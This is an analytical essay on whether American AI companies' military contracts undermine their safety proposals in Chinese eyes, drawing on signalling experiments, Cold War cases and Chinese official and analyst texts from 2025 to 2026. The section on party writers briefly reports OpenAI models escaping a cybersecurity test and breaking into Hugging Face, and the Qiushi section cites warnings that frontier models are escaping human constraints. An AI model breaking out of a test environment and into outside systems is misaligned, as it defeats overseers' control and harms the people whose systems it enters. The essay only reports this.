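When observers disagree about a company, a costly signal may push them further apart. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) found a similar effect in survey experiments on the American public about the nuclear agreement with Iran. Some participants learned of costly concessions by Iran. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, while those with a more suspicious outlook tended to dismiss the concessions, which widened the gap between the two groups. On the standard theory, the concessions should have reassured those who doubted Iran's intentions.

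Different starting beliefs alone need not have this effect. Suppose one observer gives a company a 0.60 chance of being steadfast and another gives it 0.20, and both think a sacrifice is three times as likely from a steadfast company as from a pliable one. After the company makes the sacrifice, their beliefs rise to 0.82 and 0.43, and the gap between them stays at about 0.40. If the second observer instead suspects a stunt and thinks the sacrifice is only 1.2 times as likely from a steadfast company, his belief rises to just 0.23 and the gap grows to 0.59.

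The sceptic is right to discount the company's sacrifice if he has good reason to think it would make the same sacrifice for publicity. Schneier and Sanders discounted Anthropic's refusal on similar grounds. Kertzer and colleagues use the term "motivated scepticism" for a readiness to accept such explanations when they fit one's outlook and to resist them when they don't. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this from sound judgement.

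People seem to doubt hostile acts less than friendly ones. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that a representative sample of Americans believed a foreign state was hostile when it mobilised even a small part of its army, but did not believe a state was friendly when it withdrew a large part. Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, argue that this negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good, affects international politics generally.

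A small bias can do a lot of harm if it applies every time. Suppose an observer's trust in a company starts at 0.40, and the company does one reassuring thing with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one alarming thing with a ratio of one third. The two should cancel out. If he counts the reassuring act as only 1.5, his trust falls to 0.25, and after a second such pair to about 0.14, roughly a third of where it started.

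This is how a hostile observer could give military contracts more weight than safety statements, even if the contracts are weak evidence. He would take each contract at face value and look for an ulterior motive behind each statement. He would probably look for one behind a refusal like Anthropic's too, which would make refusing a poor way to reach the people who distrust American AI companies most.

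### Chinese and American participants

The experiments on threats, Iran and mobilisation are mainly evidence of how Americans and Israelis judge others. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence in both publics of security-dilemma thinking, in which people see their own country's military preparations as defensive and don't realise that the other side finds them threatening. This finding gives little reason, at least on this point, to treat Chinese suspicion as a special case.

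They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. Its effect depended on what participants already believed. People may become more willing to compromise if they imagine a frightened rival, but more hostile if they imagine an ambitious one. In a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns American policymakers that perspective taking and empathy carry risks.

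An American official might imagine how the Pentagon's awards look from Beijing and conclude that they need explaining. A Chinese official who imagines himself in Washington's place might conclude that any sensible American government would use its AI companies against China, because he would do so himself. His serious effort to understand the other side would then have made him more suspicious.

Most officials also work in groups, which may make them slower to change their minds. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups at first rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and revised their views less when they received new information. So if a ministry had already decided by 2024 that American AI companies were arms of the state, a single refusal in 2026 might do little to change that view.

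### When the sender is a company

In all these experiments, the sender is a state or an anonymous player. None tests what people conclude when a private company calls for international limits on AI and then signs a contract with its own country's military.

The students at Purdue did not have to consider whether their partner was acting for someone else. Anyone judging a company's contract must consider this, because the contract may be evidence about the government that hired the company rather than about the company itself.

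An experiment on this would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give Chinese participants, ideally people who advise the government, a short description of an American AI company. The description would mention a safety statement, a military contract, both or neither, assigned at random. Another group would read that the company had refused a contract. Participants would then judge separately whether the company was sincere, whether it could influence Washington, and whether Washington intended to limit its military use of AI.

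If the contract lowered only the last estimate, people would be treating it as information about the United States and might think no worse of the company. If the statement became less convincing only when shown with the contract, that would be direct evidence that acts outweigh words. Varying the order would also help, since the Tingley and Walter result suggests that a statement should be more convincing if people read it before they see the company act. Without such data, applying the existing experiments to AI companies relies on analogy.

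### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

Archives cover people whom surveys rarely reach. In *International Security*, Yarhi-Milo drew on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judged their adversaries' long-term intentions. She examined British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied on personal impressions and on acts that stood out to them or fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence services paid most attention to the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count.

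Reagan, for example, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. He first met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, and they met again in Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow. By his own later account, they became something close to friends. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era".

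The American intelligence services were slower to revise their estimates. They had followed Soviet missiles, tanks and submarines for decades, and the Soviet Union was still modernising its forces in the mid-1980s. An analyst who judged intentions by weapons might see Moscow's friendlier tone as a way to gain time. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until late 1987, saw the same gestures as the president but remained convinced that Soviet aims had not changed.

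Reagan had evidence besides the meetings. By the time he spoke in Moscow, the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to destroy its intermediate-range missiles and had begun to leave Afghanistan, both of which required sacrifices. Someone who ignored Gorbachev's personality could have reached the same conclusion by 1988. Reagan and his intelligence services differed in what they looked at along the way.

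A single act can move a leader just as strongly in the other direction. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. His advisers had already argued for more than two years over what Soviet behaviour in Africa meant. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, saw it as part of a wider pattern of expansion, while Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, was more inclined to explain it by local circumstances.

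Soviet intelligence was watching American behaviour during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Quek uses the crisis to show that acts that barely affect the fighting can still convince an opponent. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba and closer surveillance of the island. He also reinforced the American base at Guantanamo and evacuated the families living there. The blockade alone did not persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down.

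Just before he wrote to Kennedy on 26 October to propose a peaceful settlement, Khrushchev received three important pieces of intelligence. The Pentagon had put American forces on DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for nuclear war. An American journalist had let Soviet agents know that the US government was about to intervene in Cuba. And Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties.

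A government has little reason to prepare hospitals unless it expects a battle. The hospital order was therefore what signalling theory calls an index, as well as a cost, and it was convincing partly because the Americans seemed to be doing it for their own purposes. The journalist's information was only words, but it probably carried weight because he did not seem to be delivering an official message and because the alert and the hospital order were consistent with it.

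Words may also have helped end the crisis. Tingley and Walter note that many people credit Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, although historians who worked in Soviet archives argue that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he heard that Kennedy had agreed. Even in one of the best-documented crises in history, it is hard to say how much weight a leader gave to a promise and how much to the military preparations around it.

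### Who would notice an AI contract

An intelligence analyst who follows the American military is the most likely reader of a Pentagon contract notice. He can use it to decide where to look for evidence of what American forces can do. But AI is harder to count than missiles. From a $200 million ceiling with $2 million committed, he can learn little about how many headquarters use a model, or for what. He would learn more from evidence that commanders had come to depend on it, such as Michael's figures in September 2026 on how much classified work the Pentagon had moved from Claude to other suppliers.

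The same analyst has less reason to study a company's safety policy, because he learns nothing about American forces from it unless it stops the Pentagon from using something. He would notice Anthropic's dispute mainly as a possible interruption in supply, and would lose interest once ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude. He may well report the contracts and leave out the safety statements without comparing the two.

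Heads of government are unlikely to read procurement notices. They are more likely to remember the news that the US military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, or Trump's public attack on Anthropic a few weeks later, because both events were vivid and involved a president. Leaders who have met Altman or Amodei may give more weight to their impression of him than to anything his company has signed. Those who already distrust the United States will probably see the Maduro operation as proof of what American AI is for, and the dispute with Anthropic as a quarrel between Americans.

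Diplomats who negotiate on AI have the most reason to read the safety statements closely, because they need to know which limits American companies and officials might accept. They are also the most likely to notice that the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023 had become an American-led forum by July 2026. A military contract matters to them if it changes what the company is willing to propose or how much US officials listen to it.

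A government's overall view therefore depends partly on which of these people writes the briefing. A briefing from military intelligence will probably give more space to the contracts than to the statements, which could lead to a tougher policy even if nobody in the government had concluded that Altman was insincere.

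## What rival governments have said

Governments keep their internal briefings secret, but China's ministries and the Communist Party's main journal have commented publicly on American AI. In six Chinese texts from 2026, officials and party writers criticise the US government or unnamed countries more than the companies. None of the texts cites a military contract as a reason to distrust a company's safety proposals. They are poor evidence of Russian views. Russia has no AI developer near the frontier and would lose less from international limits, so it could well read the same contracts differently.

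### Silence after the 2025 awards

China's Foreign Ministry holds a press conference on most weekdays. The day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, reporters asked about Iran, Ecuador, desertification and Taiwan's restrictions on two Chinese technology firms, but nobody mentioned OpenAI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2025*, 2025). The ministry's transcripts for 18, 19 and 20 June do not mention the award either. The Pentagon's July awards did not come up on 15 or 16 July.

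This silence is weak evidence, because a spokesman mostly answers questions. But reporters had many chances to ask. Reuters, Bloomberg and AFP attended several of these briefings, as did the Russian state outlets RT and RIA Novosti in July. Shenzhen TV, the Chinese broadcaster that asked about the Pentagon's AI plans in March 2026, used its question on 17 June 2025 to ask about a statement by Arab and Islamic foreign ministers. If Beijing had wanted to raise OpenAI's award publicly, a state broadcaster could have asked about it.

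The ministry may also have regarded the awards as a business matter. On 15 July Bloomberg asked about Nvidia's chip sales to China, and the spokesman, Lin Jian, replied, "Usually, we do not comment on business activities." But he then criticised the politicisation of technology and trade.

As an illustration, if a government troubled by the awards had a 20% chance of raising them at one of these six briefings, and an untroubled government had a 5% chance, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. An observer who had thought Beijing equally likely to be troubled or untroubled would then lower the probability that it was troubled only from 50% to 46%. The observer would learn nothing about the Defence Ministry, which holds its own briefings, or about Beijing's reaction to the 2024 deals.

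### March 2026: complaints about the Pentagon

On 3 March 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), which gives spokeswoman Mao Ning's reply to a question from Shenzhen TV. The broadcaster had asked about reports that the Pentagon and AI companies were discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws the US could exploit in a conflict. Mao accused the US government of asking major technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", where "targets" must mean goals.

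Mao blamed the US government for asking. She did not criticise the companies or say whether any had agreed. She also said that the United States had been attacking, and preparing to attack, China's critical infrastructure since before AI came along. An official who believes this would see a Pentagon contract as a new way for the United States to do what it already intended, so he would learn something from it about American capabilities but little about American intentions.

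The ministry posted Mao's reply four days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. She could have used either event to support her accusation, but she mentioned neither.

The Defence Ministry came closer to addressing the Anthropic dispute on 11 March. A reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, to letting it influence war decisions too much, and to giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death". He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue absolute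 military dominance.

Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026) also quoted Jiang as saying that the dystopia in the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true", a line missing from Xinhua's English report. The Pakistani newspaper's article also explained the Anthropic dispute and mentioned xAI's Grok. Neither report quotes Jiang naming either company, though a reader skimming Dawn's article might think he had named both.

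Jiang's objection to algorithms deciding who dies is close to Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, but he did not mention that the company had just lost its government business partly over this issue. One likely reason is that Anthropic was an awkward ally for Beijing, having cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and supported chip export controls. Jiang criticised the Pentagon's demands and the actions of American forces, but not OpenAI's acceptance of the "all lawful purposes" clause.

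### Why China does not condemn military AI as such

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, set out its general position on military AI at UN exchanges on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military use of AI an irreversible trend and urged prudence, multilateral consultation and a suitable role for the United Nations. He also wanted "all relevant weapon systems" to remain under human control. Jiang had used nearly the same phrase in March. Neither report specifies which systems are relevant, so Beijing could later decide that the rule does not apply to a weapon it wants.

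A government that accepts military AI in principle cannot easily condemn a company just for supplying its own country's armed forces. It can more easily criticise how those forces use the technology, as Jiang did.

### How Beijing answered a safety proposal

The closest thing to a direct official answer to the companies' safety statements came in September, after Amodei published an essay on the 12th calling for slower AI development. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that he thought a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. But he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

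Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that he condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xinhua cited the weekend's calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as background, so an English reader could easily conclude that Beijing was dismissing the dangers of AI.

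Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) gives a different account, in which Guo was objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. In Chinese, Guo spoke of people "spreading various threat narratives". The newspaper said the question was about American AI companies' claims that China's progress threatened the United States, and did not mention a slowdown.

Guo dismissed a safety proposal, apparently because its author had combined it with a plan to keep China behind. He could have given the same answer if Anthropic had never worked for the Pentagon.

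Party writers sometimes treat American warnings about AI as credible. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) named OpenAI and explained the break-in at length in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. To show that experts take the risk seriously, Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Musk's repeated warnings that AI could escape human control.

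Zhong did not mention that Musk's company xAI had by then held a Pentagon agreement for a year. This is a single commentary, and one can believe Musk about the dangers of AI without trusting his intentions. Still, a party outlet cited him as a source despite the agreement.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The most authoritative of the six texts, Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared in *Qiushi* itself in mid-November. Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might threaten human survival. Qing also wrote that armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons faster, that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. International law does not settle who would be guilty of a resulting war crime.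 Qing did not attribute any of this to the United States or to a company.

Later in the essay, Qing blamed "certain countries" for the decline of trust between the great powers. Qing said they had treated AI too much as a security matter and a political tool, repeatedly imposed export controls, and set up exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing argued that this had stalled cooperation on controlling military AI, sharing open-source technology and assessing risks jointly.

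Qing complained specifically about export controls and clubs. The closest Qing came to the Pentagon contracts was an appeal to stop treating AI as a tool and a weapon in great-power rivalry. Party writing is often indirect, so the lack of names means little, but the choice of grievances is more informative. If party theorists thought the contracts had seriously damaged trust, this was a natural place to mention them.

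Qing recommended starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, while holding a longer dialogue on autonomous weapons. These projects may be useful in themselves, but they would probably build little trust, because even a hostile government would be willing to cooperate on disaster relief.

On 27 November, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") republished the part about the dangers without the passage on export controls and clubs. The editors may have cut that passage for length, but they were willing to publish a warning about losing control of AI without using it to accuse Washington.

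### Do officials treat the companies as instruments?

| Text in 2026 | Company named | Military contract cited | Companies' safety statements | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, 3 March | None, only "major tech companies" | No, but the question concerned talks about partnerships | Not mentioned | US government |
| Defence Ministry, 11 March | None | No, but the question concerned the Pentagon's demands | Not mentioned | US military conduct, by implication |
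| Address to UN exchanges, 15 June | None | No | Not mentioned | Nobody |
| Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, 24 July | OpenAI | No | Musk's warnings, cited with approval | Lax US regulation |
| Foreign Ministry, 14 September | None in the answer | No | Answer to a question about Amodei's essay | Spreaders of "threat narratives" |
| *Qiushi* essay, November | None | No | Not mentioned | Unnamed "certain countries" |

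When Chinese officials complain about American military AI, they complain about the US government, but it is less clear that they regard the companies as its instruments. Mao came closest to saying so, but if a government has to ask a company for help, the company might refuse. Qing wrote that a few developed countries hold 86 per cent of the world's AI start-ups, as though companies belonged to countries, but Western writers often use the same shorthand.

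Zhong's complaint in July was almost the opposite of Mao's. Zhong argued that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and cited OpenAI's break-in as proof. At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV took a similar view. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the account accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and wanted the United States to prove, before any substantive talks, that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. That demand suggests the writer did not see the companies as obedient arms of the state.

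A Chinese official could hold both views if he thought the US government gives its companies orders on military matters but is lenient with them on safety. He might also use whichever criticism suits the occasion.

Diplomatic habit also explains some of the pattern. Foreign ministries deal mainly with other governments, so Mao and Guo would probably have avoided naming a company whatever they thought of its independence. Beijing did name Anduril when it sanctioned the company, but the absence of company names in ministry statements is still only slight evidence that officials see the companies and the state as one.

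### Public complaints and private assessments

China lost nothing by Jiang's statement in March, which presented it as the more careful military power and promoted AI governance centred on the United Nations. Both may appeal to countries that worry about American force. The Chinese government would have made the same statement whether it was deeply alarmed by the Pentagon's demands or merely glad to see Washington embarrassed.

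The promise to keep weapons under human control could constrain Beijing slightly, because other governments could quote it if China fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The promise doesn't define the word "relevant", which weakens that constraint.

Qing's warning about losing control of AI is somewhat better evidence of what the party believes than the passage about "certain countries", which is closer to what Chinese diplomats say abroad. The party's own officials read *Qiushi*, and the warning does not particularly flatter China, because the danger applies to Chinese models as much as American ones.

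Guo's answer in September shows that a public rebuke can mislead. On the same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Guo's remark about "fear-mongering", read alone, could have suggested that Beijing thought those risks were imaginary.

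Chinese officials may also worry a good deal about the contracts without mentioning them in public. Mao said that China had conveyed its "deep concern" about American cyber operations to Washington "through multiple channels". If Chinese diplomats named OpenAI or Anthropic privately, that would be better evidence of their concern than a press conference, though they would still have chosen their words for an American audience.

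## What Chinese analysts and media have written

Chinese commentators name American AI companies far more readily than Chinese ministries do, and since early 2026 they have written mostly about Anthropic. Many distrust it, usually because of its commercial interests or its treatment of Chinese customers and competitors, and less often because of its military work. The clearest example of criticism based on military work is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), in which Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) used Anthropic's work for the National Security Agency (NSA) to question the company's call for a global pause in AI development.

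### Before the dispute

Some early Chinese-language coverage of the military deals came from American journalists. In *从Meta到OpenAI,人工智能公司正展开新"地盘争夺战"* ("From Meta to OpenAI, AI companies open a new turf war"), published in Fortune's Chinese edition, Hays (2024) described the Pentagon as Silicon Valley's new best friend. She attributed the relationship to the enormous expense of generative AI, which put developers under pressure to earn back some of the cost.

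The *Global Times*, a nationalist party newspaper, was more hostile, but mainly towards other companies. In *美国“新军工”企业玩转军政商“旋转门”* ("America's 'new arms makers' and the revolving door"), published in April 2025, Dai and Li (2025) attacked Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX. They objected to officials moving between government and these firms, to Palantir staff who talk of a cold war with China, and to Anduril's arms sales to Taiwan. They mentioned OpenAI only in a list of companies bidding alongside Palantir and Anduril, although it had begun an anti-drone partnership with Anduril four months earlier. Lü Xiang, an America specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that these firms were still immature and that AI in command systems would need much more testing.

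After OpenAI's Pentagon award, the business site TMTPost published a long article in English, *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang called government demand a "financial lifeline" for many AI companies whose commercial growth was stalling. This described OpenAI poorly, because its revenue was growing quickly. Zhang also dated Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon to 2025, but Chatham House's *Silicon Valley's national security pivot will only accelerate* (2024) had already reported its launch in November 2024.

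In the article, Zhang criticised OpenAI and Google for abandoning their limits on military work, but drew no conclusion about what this meant for China or whether the companies' calls for international cooperation were still credible.

### Two surveys of the reaction

The dispute of February 2026 prompted far more commentary. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* soon after Trump's order. The article translated passages from news sites, business outlets and two columns on Guancha, a nationalist opinion site, and described the mood on social media. The Atlantic Council's analysis, published after Anthropic had gone to court, drew on social, official and semi-official media.

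Neither survey explains how the texts were chosen or how many were read, so readers cannot tell how common any opinion was. The Atlantic Council names only one commentator, the researcher Gao Lingyun. ChinaTalk names its source outlets but rarely the writers. Neither survey cites a military or academic journal.

ChinaTalk also quotes several Taiwanese writers, whose interests are very different from Beijing's. Pei-Shiue Hsieh of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research feared that if other companies followed Anthropic, the American military would fall behind China's.

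### Company ethics and state power

Many Chinese commentators concluded that a company cannot hold its government to a safety promise. TMTPost, in a passage that ChinaTalk translated, predicted that idealists who try to combine commerce and ethics would end up "under the wheels of power". The Atlantic Council quotes Gao as saying that Washington uses national security to make companies serve its interests. Other commentators in the same survey argued that a company can choose whether to join a defence programme, but not how the armed forces then use its product.

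These writers took their evidence from Hegseth's ultimatum rather than the 2025 contracts. Their claim about state control has some support, since the Pentagon found other suppliers within months. But Anthropic kept its two limits and won one of its court cases.

According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled long ago whether an AI company can refuse the army, because nobody there ever pretended that one could. They may therefore have been more surprised that Anthropic tried to refuse than that it lost. The ethics of autonomous weapons are less settled in China. In February 2025, the scholar Zhu Qichao wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, that it was still unclear who should be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes in war.

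State media in English were more sympathetic to Anthropic. Yang (2026) interviewed two scholars for the *China Daily* article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for their safeguards teaches the industry to put contracts ahead of safety constraints. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan warned that American companies would have to put national security above ethics or face sanctions, and that the line between commercial and military technology would blur. In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fudan's summary of his interview, Jiang also urged the major powers to agree on red lines for military AI.

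Sun thought the biggest obstacles to such an agreement were the lack of common definitions and the lack of even minimal political trust between the great powers. He did not attribute the lack of trust to AI contracts.

Li (2026), in *Do we want a world in which algorithms hold the trigger?*, went further in the same newspaper and praised Anthropic for trying "to do the responsible thing". Li wrote that other big names in AI had given up their pledges against weapons work, and added, "If you play nice with the generals, you get the contracts." Li treated a contract as evidence that a company had given way, but used this to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons rather than to dismiss a safety proposal.

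CGAIG's *Drawing the Line* (2026), by Zhang Aoran, makes the most careful argument from contract terms. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Zhang looked at press reports of Google's terms. The contract reportedly contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

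Zhang Aoran concluded that a company's published principles may not become verifiable limits on a classified network. A foreign government has few ways to find out what a model is doing there, even if Google's managers are sincere about their principles.

Zhang Aoran declines to blame AI for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because the public evidence is too thin, and applies the same worries about human control and accountability to China's armed forces. The article is therefore not simply an attempt to embarrass Washington. But its subject is limits on military use of AI, and it does not settle whether the companies are sincere when they call for international cooperation.

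### Caught by its own warnings

Many people in China delighted in the irony that Washington was giving Anthropic a label previously associated with Huawei, when the company had warned Washington about Chinese AI more insistently than its competitors. According to the Atlantic Council, the argument behind the mockery was that American companies had described AI as vital to national security in order to win contracts, favourable rules and protection from Chinese competitors. Amodei had even compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The more the government believed such claims, the stronger its case for taking control, since governments do not usually let private companies set the terms for nuclear weapons.

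CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, makes a version of this argument about a later episode. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models, a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls. Yao and Guo date the essay to 11 June, while Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates it to 10 June. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

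Yao and Guo read the essay as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration, and the order as a sign that siding with the government does not protect a company from it. Their reading of the order is better supported than their reading of Amodei's motives. He was already calling for chip controls before the dispute with the Pentagon became public, so he needed no new reason to do so in June.

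They also noticed that the essay proposed legislation banning only the "domestic" use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave the United States free to use them abroad. The limit Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon in February had no exception for use abroad. Still, a Chinese reader would have good reason to ask why the essay did not include the wider rule.

### Limits in both directions

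Xinzhi Observatory, one of the two Guancha columns in ChinaTalk's survey, argued that Anthropic had been consistent. It said Amodei fears very capable AI in anyone's hands, including the American military's, and that this fear explains both his accusation that Chinese companies copied Claude and his refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of it. The column acknowledged that Anthropic had added to the American story of a technology contest with China, but did not think the company had started from hostility to any country.

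This interpretation comes closest of these to treating Anthropic's refusal as a costly signal. An observer who accepts it should think better of the company's principles but need not feel safer, because a company that sincerely fears the spread of powerful AI would also try to keep it from China.

Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the column's theory well. The company restricted customers because they were under Chinese control, and Amodei's June essay, which appeared after the column, divided the world into democracies and others. Even so, Guancha, a nationalist Chinese site, was willing to publish a fairly sympathetic account of Anthropic. The other Guancha column, Guanxin, called the company a thief at about the same time.

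### Fudan on the call for a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. The company wanted leading laboratories in several countries to be able to slow down or pause together, with checks that each was complying. Yao and colleagues, a group of Chinese analysts, responded on 17 June that helping intelligence agencies with offensive cyber operations while asking for a global pause "reduces the persuasive authority of the proposal".

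The facts behind this passage are mostly correct. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reported in August that officials were testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model could break into well-protected foreign networks. Yao and colleagues added, from the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency.

The Fudan account is less accurate about the Pentagon contract. It claims that the July 2025 award made Claude the first frontier model cleared for classified American networks. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026) had also dated Claude's entry to that month. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Claude reached classified systems through Palantir, separately from the $200 million pilot programme. The three other companies that received the same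 award were not yet on those systems as of March 2026. The Fudan account therefore overstates the importance of the award and understates that of the November 2024 Palantir partnership.

Yao and Li also suggested that Anthropic angered the Pentagon by asking about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Later court findings give little support to the idea that this started the dispute.

Security work was one of several objections to the pause. Yao and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before its report, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. They argued that a reputation for safety would appeal to investors and that a pause would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Weijin Research, a Chinese analysis firm quoted by ChinaTalk, had also described Anthropic's safety principles as a commercial "moat".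 Anthropic released two new models five days after calling for a pause.

Yao and colleagues also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, and again cited the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, which they argued were drawing AI development into classified settings. But running a finished model on a classified network does not hide the data centre where the company trained it. The agreements would obstruct verification mainly if companies began to train models in secret for the military.

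The paper's case against the proposal doesn't depend on its points about the Pentagon and the NSA. But its complaint about the NSA adds a concern the others lack, that the networks the agency might attack could be Chinese.

### Contracts or China policy

Anthropic had given Chinese readers reasons to distrust it that were unrelated to the Pentagon. In September 2025, according to ChinaTalk, it barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, a personal newsletter by mayaakim, reports that Anthropic also lobbied for tighter chip controls and spent more than $1 million on this in one quarter. It also describes a researcher who left Anthropic and attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to the company's stance on China.

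On 23 February 2026, the day before Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* named the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic alleged that they had used fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

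CGAIG's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called the crackdown a double standard. It cited Stanford and Berkeley researchers who had trained models on the output of OpenAI's systems, and Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. It also cited the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi. That example does not work, because Moonshot had released Kimi for others to build on, and building on it was not distillation.

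The same article makes a more damaging point about the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to advance safety research. CGAIG cites a Bloomberg report that, by April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese companies that copied their models. A Chinese official who knew this could reasonably hesitate to accept the companies' next invitation to cooperate on safety, even if none of them had ever worked for the Pentagon.

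One rough way to separate the causes is to ask whether each text's main complaint would survive if the military work had never happened.

| Text | Main complaint | Without the military work |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Li, April 2025 | Defence start-ups have too much influence in Washington | Falls, but it hardly concerns frontier AI companies |
| Zhang, July 2025 | AI companies are coming to depend on government money | Falls |
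| Guanxin, in ChinaTalk | Anthropic copies others and accuses China of copying | Survives |
| TMTPost, in ChinaTalk | The state crushes companies with principles | Falls, since it rests on the dispute |
| Li, April 2026 | Washington punishes restraint | Falls |
| CGAIG on distillation, May 2026 | American companies apply a double standard | Survives |
| Zhang Aoran, June 2026 | Nobody can verify limits on classified networks | Falls |
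| Yao and Guo, June 2026 | Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic and American strategy | Survives |
| Yao and colleagues, June 2026 | The call for a pause is self-interested and impractical | Mostly survives |

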